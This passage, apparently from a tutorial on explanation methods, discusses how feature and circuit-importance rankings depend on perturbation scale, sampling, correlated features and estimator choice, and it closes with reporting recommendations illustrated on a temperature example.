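If the ranking of features changes with the size of the perturbation, it holds for only some of the changes being considered. In the temperature example, the running cost is ½x₁², plus 10 when x₂ is beyond about ±2. If both features have a standard deviation of 0.5, omitting x₁ gives a loss of 0.031 and omitting x₂ a loss of only 0.006. If the standard deviation is 1, omitting x₂ gives the larger loss.

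A variogram shows such changes at every scale. *sensobol* (2021) defines it as half the variance of the difference between the outputs at two points a distance h apart. Plotting it against h for each feature shows how large a change must be before the feature matters. *Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices?* (2020) reports that this approach grew out of the criticism that the analyst's choice of step size can strongly affect Morris's scores. The paper argues, however, that information about scale is relevant only in specific contexts.

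Rankings can also change with the starting input. An analyst can check this by repeating the local calculation at several real inputs, though matching rankings are weak evidence that the ranking holds at other inputs. In the temperature example, there is an 80% chance that 20 random starting inputs all miss the steep part of the step, so that every calculation shows no effect from x₂.

Rankings of a language model's components have the same problem. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that even exact patching scores varied widely between prompts of the same kind. They recommend repeating the whole selection on bootstrap samples of the prompts and reporting how much the resulting selections overlap. The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of components two selections share divided by the number that appear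 in either. Two lists of ten with eight in common have an index of 8/12, or 0.67.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) shows that some of this variation comes from the estimator. Its method, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activation during that step, whereas EAP-IG multiplies an average gradient by the total change. Across repeated samples of 1,000 prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's.

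Some of the variation comes from the model itself. When Wu and colleagues worded the same grammatical task in different ways, GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two groups with almost no connections in common. Using more prompts would make an average over both groups more precise, but the average would still describe neither group well. Explaining each group separately, as regional explanations do for tabular models, would be more accurate.

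Another warning sign is a large gap between the predicted and actual changes in output. To measure it, the analyst perturbs the input, predicts the change in output from the scores and runs the model to find the actual change. Sarpong and Commey call the mean squared gap "infidelity" when the prediction is a weighted sum of the feature changes. The gap can also be measured for a second-order approximation. At the origin in the temperature example, the mean squared gap is 0.0056 for perturbations with a standard deviation of 0.5 and 4.4 for a standard deviation of 1, close to the output variance of 4.67.

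A good overall match can hide one serious error. Zhang and Wang report that attribution patching found 19 of the 20 most important attention heads in GPT-2 on the IOI task, missing only a fourth-layer head whose effect it greatly underestimated. The reliability score can flag such errors, but running the model on a sample of components outside the shortlist checks for them more directly.

The last sign is that a few test inputs account for most of the distortion. The analyst can sort the squared errors and add up the largest 5%. If the errors followed a normal distribution, these would account for about 28% of the total. In the temperature example with x₁ kept, about 5% of inputs account for 95% of the total. The analyst can examine these inputs, which often reveal the missing feature.

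Large relative errors can be misleading, however. Wu and colleagues traced extremely poor faithfulness scores to division by the model's own change in output. If that change is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.05, the relative error is 400%, although the difference is only 0.04. Distortion avoids this problem because it averages the squared errors before dividing by the variance of all outputs.

### How many test inputs are enough

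If a region has probability p, the chance that n random inputs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, n must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), which is close to 3/p when p is small.

| Share of inputs in the region | Inputs for a 95% chance of one hit | Inputs to estimate the share with a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1% | 58 | 1,900 |
| 1% | 299 | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100,000 |
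| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1,000,000 |

In the first row, 57 inputs fall just short of 95%. The values in the last column are much larger because a single hit shows that something happens in the region but gives little information about how much distortion it causes. In the temperature example with x₁ kept, the distortion estimated from 58 inputs has a standard error of 2.4, more than half the true value of 4.17.

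By the same formula, if none of 1,000 fresh inputs has a large error, the analyst can be 95% confident that large errors affect less than 0.3% of inputs. If the output is a probability, no squared error can exceed 1, so these inputs add less than 0.003 to the distortion. The test gives no such bound when the output has no upper limit, as with a repair bill.

Stability tests need enough samples too. Pereira and colleagues perturbed each input 20 times and recorded the average and largest change in its explanation. For one group of models, the average change in feature ablation's explanations never exceeded 0.86, but the largest reached 72.6. The largest of 20 changes can't be more than 20 times their average, so the two figures must come from separate sets of perturbations. Twenty perturbations were evidently too few to find the extreme changes reliably.

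### Sampling rare regions on purpose

An analyst who suspects that a particular region matters can sample it more heavily and correct for this afterwards. Stratified sampling divides the inputs into groups with known probabilities, samples each group separately and weights the results:

estimated distortion = Σ (probability of the group) × (mean squared error in the group)

Suppose the engineer suspects that errors are large at temperatures beyond ±1.9, which make up 5.7% of inputs, and draws 100 inputs from inside that limit and 100 from outside. With x₁ kept, the mean squared errors are about 0.21 inside the limit and 69 outside it. Weighting them by each region's share of inputs gives the correct estimate, 0.943 × 0.21 + 0.057 × 69 ≈ 4.2, while an unweighted average would give about 35. The weighted estimate has a standard error of 0.21, compared with 1.3 for 200 ordinary random inputs.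 Ordinary sampling would need about 7,600 inputs to match it.

Importance sampling replaces the groups with a different distribution, q, which produces the interesting inputs more often. Each squared error then gets the weight p(x)/q(x), where p is the original distribution:

estimated distortion = average of (p(x)/q(x)) × (squared error at x)

The estimate is unbiased because an input that q makes five times as common counts for a fifth as much. In the temperature example, the engineer could draw x₂ with a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. About 33% of draws would then fall beyond ±1.95, and the standard error with 200 draws would fall from 1.3 to 0.6. Without the weights, the estimate would be about 29.

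The weights work only if q can produce every input that contributes to the distortion. Even when the estimate is unbiased, a poor choice of q can make it misleading. If the engineer drew x₂ with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 98% of samples of 200 draws would contain no failures and give an estimate near 0.2. The remaining 2% would contain a failure with a weight in the hundreds, which would bring the average over many samples up to the correct value.

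Neither method finds a region that nobody knows to look for. Oversampling extreme temperatures does not help if the machine fails at one combination of humidity and load. For any finite set of tests, there is another model that gives the same results on all of them but behaves differently elsewhere. Clues about where to look have to come from outside the sample, such as from incident records, engineers' knowledge or the thresholds in a decision tree.

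Formal verification can replace sampling in small enough models. It proves that a property holds for every value in a continuous range. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses it to find circuits whose output stays close to the full model's when any values in the range replace the omitted activations. Circuits chosen by replacing activations with zeros or averages often failed this test. The verified circuits were of similar size but took more computation to find. The analyst has to specify the range, and the proof does not apply outside it.

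### Unrealistic test inputs

When features are correlated, resampling them independently can create inputs that never occur, and the model's errors on those inputs can dominate the test. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) makes this argument about permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values among the records and measures how much the prediction error rises.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, measured the effect of freely shuffling feature values on the Boston Housing data, which describe 506 areas by 13 features. Their model, a linear regression with pairwise interactions, predicted house values well. With free shuffling, the share of land zoned for large plots was the most important feature, with a score of about 220. Its score fell to 0.72 when they restricted the shuffling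 to plausible values.

The first score is too large to be a real effect. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that, for a perfect predictor and squared error, permutation importance with realistic values is twice the distortion from omitting the feature. A score of 220 would therefore mean a distortion of 110, but house values have a variance of only 84. SHAP had a similar problem when explaining a predicted value of 6 (in thousands of dollars), because it used artificial inputs for which the model predicted values as low as −1,000.

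How much free shuffling distorts the scores depends on the model. For a neural network trained on the same data, the score for highway access was about four times as high with free shuffling as with restricted shuffling, but the leading features stayed the same. A random forest was much less affected, probably because its predictions are averages of values in the training data and so can't become extreme.

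*Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) shows that in a linear regression, an irrelevant feature correlated with a relevant one can keep a nonzero permutation score no matter how large the test set is.

Conditional sampling avoids most unrealistic inputs by drawing the omitted feature from values that fit the others. Borgonovo and colleagues do this in five steps:

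1. Replace each feature's values with normally distributed ones in the same rank order.
2. Predict the feature in question from all the others.
3. Shuffle the prediction errors among the records.
4. Add the shuffled errors back to the predictions.
5. Convert the results to the feature's original scale.

The new records have exactly the right distribution if the features are jointly normal after step 1. In a test with two features correlated at 0.9, the correct score for each was 0.033. With free shuffling, the scores for both a linear model and a neural network stayed close to 0.167, the value for independent features. The restricted scores were close to the correct value.

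The result still depends on the sampler. A second conditional method reduced the zoning feature's score only from 220 to 54. *xplainfi* (2026) describes a software package for feature importance that offers several samplers, including one based on decision trees for data that mix numbers and categories. The paper also recommends repeating the random draws. A simple check on any sampler is to compare the model's outputs on real and resampled inputs. If some outputs on resampled inputs fall far outside the usual range, the sampler is probably creating unrealistic inputs.

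Conditional scores are low for correlated features because the other features already carry most of the information. Low scores are correct for choosing a short list, but they understate how strongly the model responds to those features. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, consider this as serious a problem as extrapolation. They propose adding up the effects of small changes along paths that stay near the data.

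Dropping several features at once can lead to a bad selection even if each has a low conditional score. In the model that adds income and savings, which have a correlation of 0.9, omitting either one leaves 5% of the variance unexplained, but omitting both leaves 100%. The analyst should remove one feature at a time and recompute the scores after each removal. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) recommends reporting both marginal and conditional results when features are strongly correlated, since the two measure different things.

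### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that explain single predictions. It covers the model and the exact output, the definition of a feature, the reference inputs, the meaning of an absent feature, and the sampling design or path. It also covers the method's mathematical guarantees, the computing budget and random seeds, a sanity check, measures of faithfulness and stability, and known weaknesses. One such sanity check replaces the model's weights with random ones and confirms that the scores change. A method that fails this check is not explaining the model, but passing it does not show that the explanation is correct.

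One of their examples is a credit model with 14 features. The disclosure states that the explanation uses 1,000 reference records and that income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated at 0.71, so the scores may understate the joint effect of these two features. It also gives an infidelity of 0.012, which is hard to judge without knowing the variance of the output.

A report on a selection of features should also state the input distribution, the size of the changes, the number of features kept, and the distortion as a share of the output variance, with a standard error. It should give the share of the distortion that comes from the largest errors, the distortion of the best alternative selection, and how often the selection changed when the analyst repeated it on new samples. If the analyst oversampled a region, the report should include the weights.

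For the temperature example, this could take a few sentences. The output is the running cost, and the two features are independent and standard normal. The explanation keeps only x₂, which has the higher total Sobol index. On 1,000 fresh inputs, the distortion is 0.50 with a standard error of 0.06, and the output variance is 4.67. Keeping x₁ instead would leave a distortion of 4.17. The test had less than a 95% chance of sampling any given region that holds under 0.3% of inputs.
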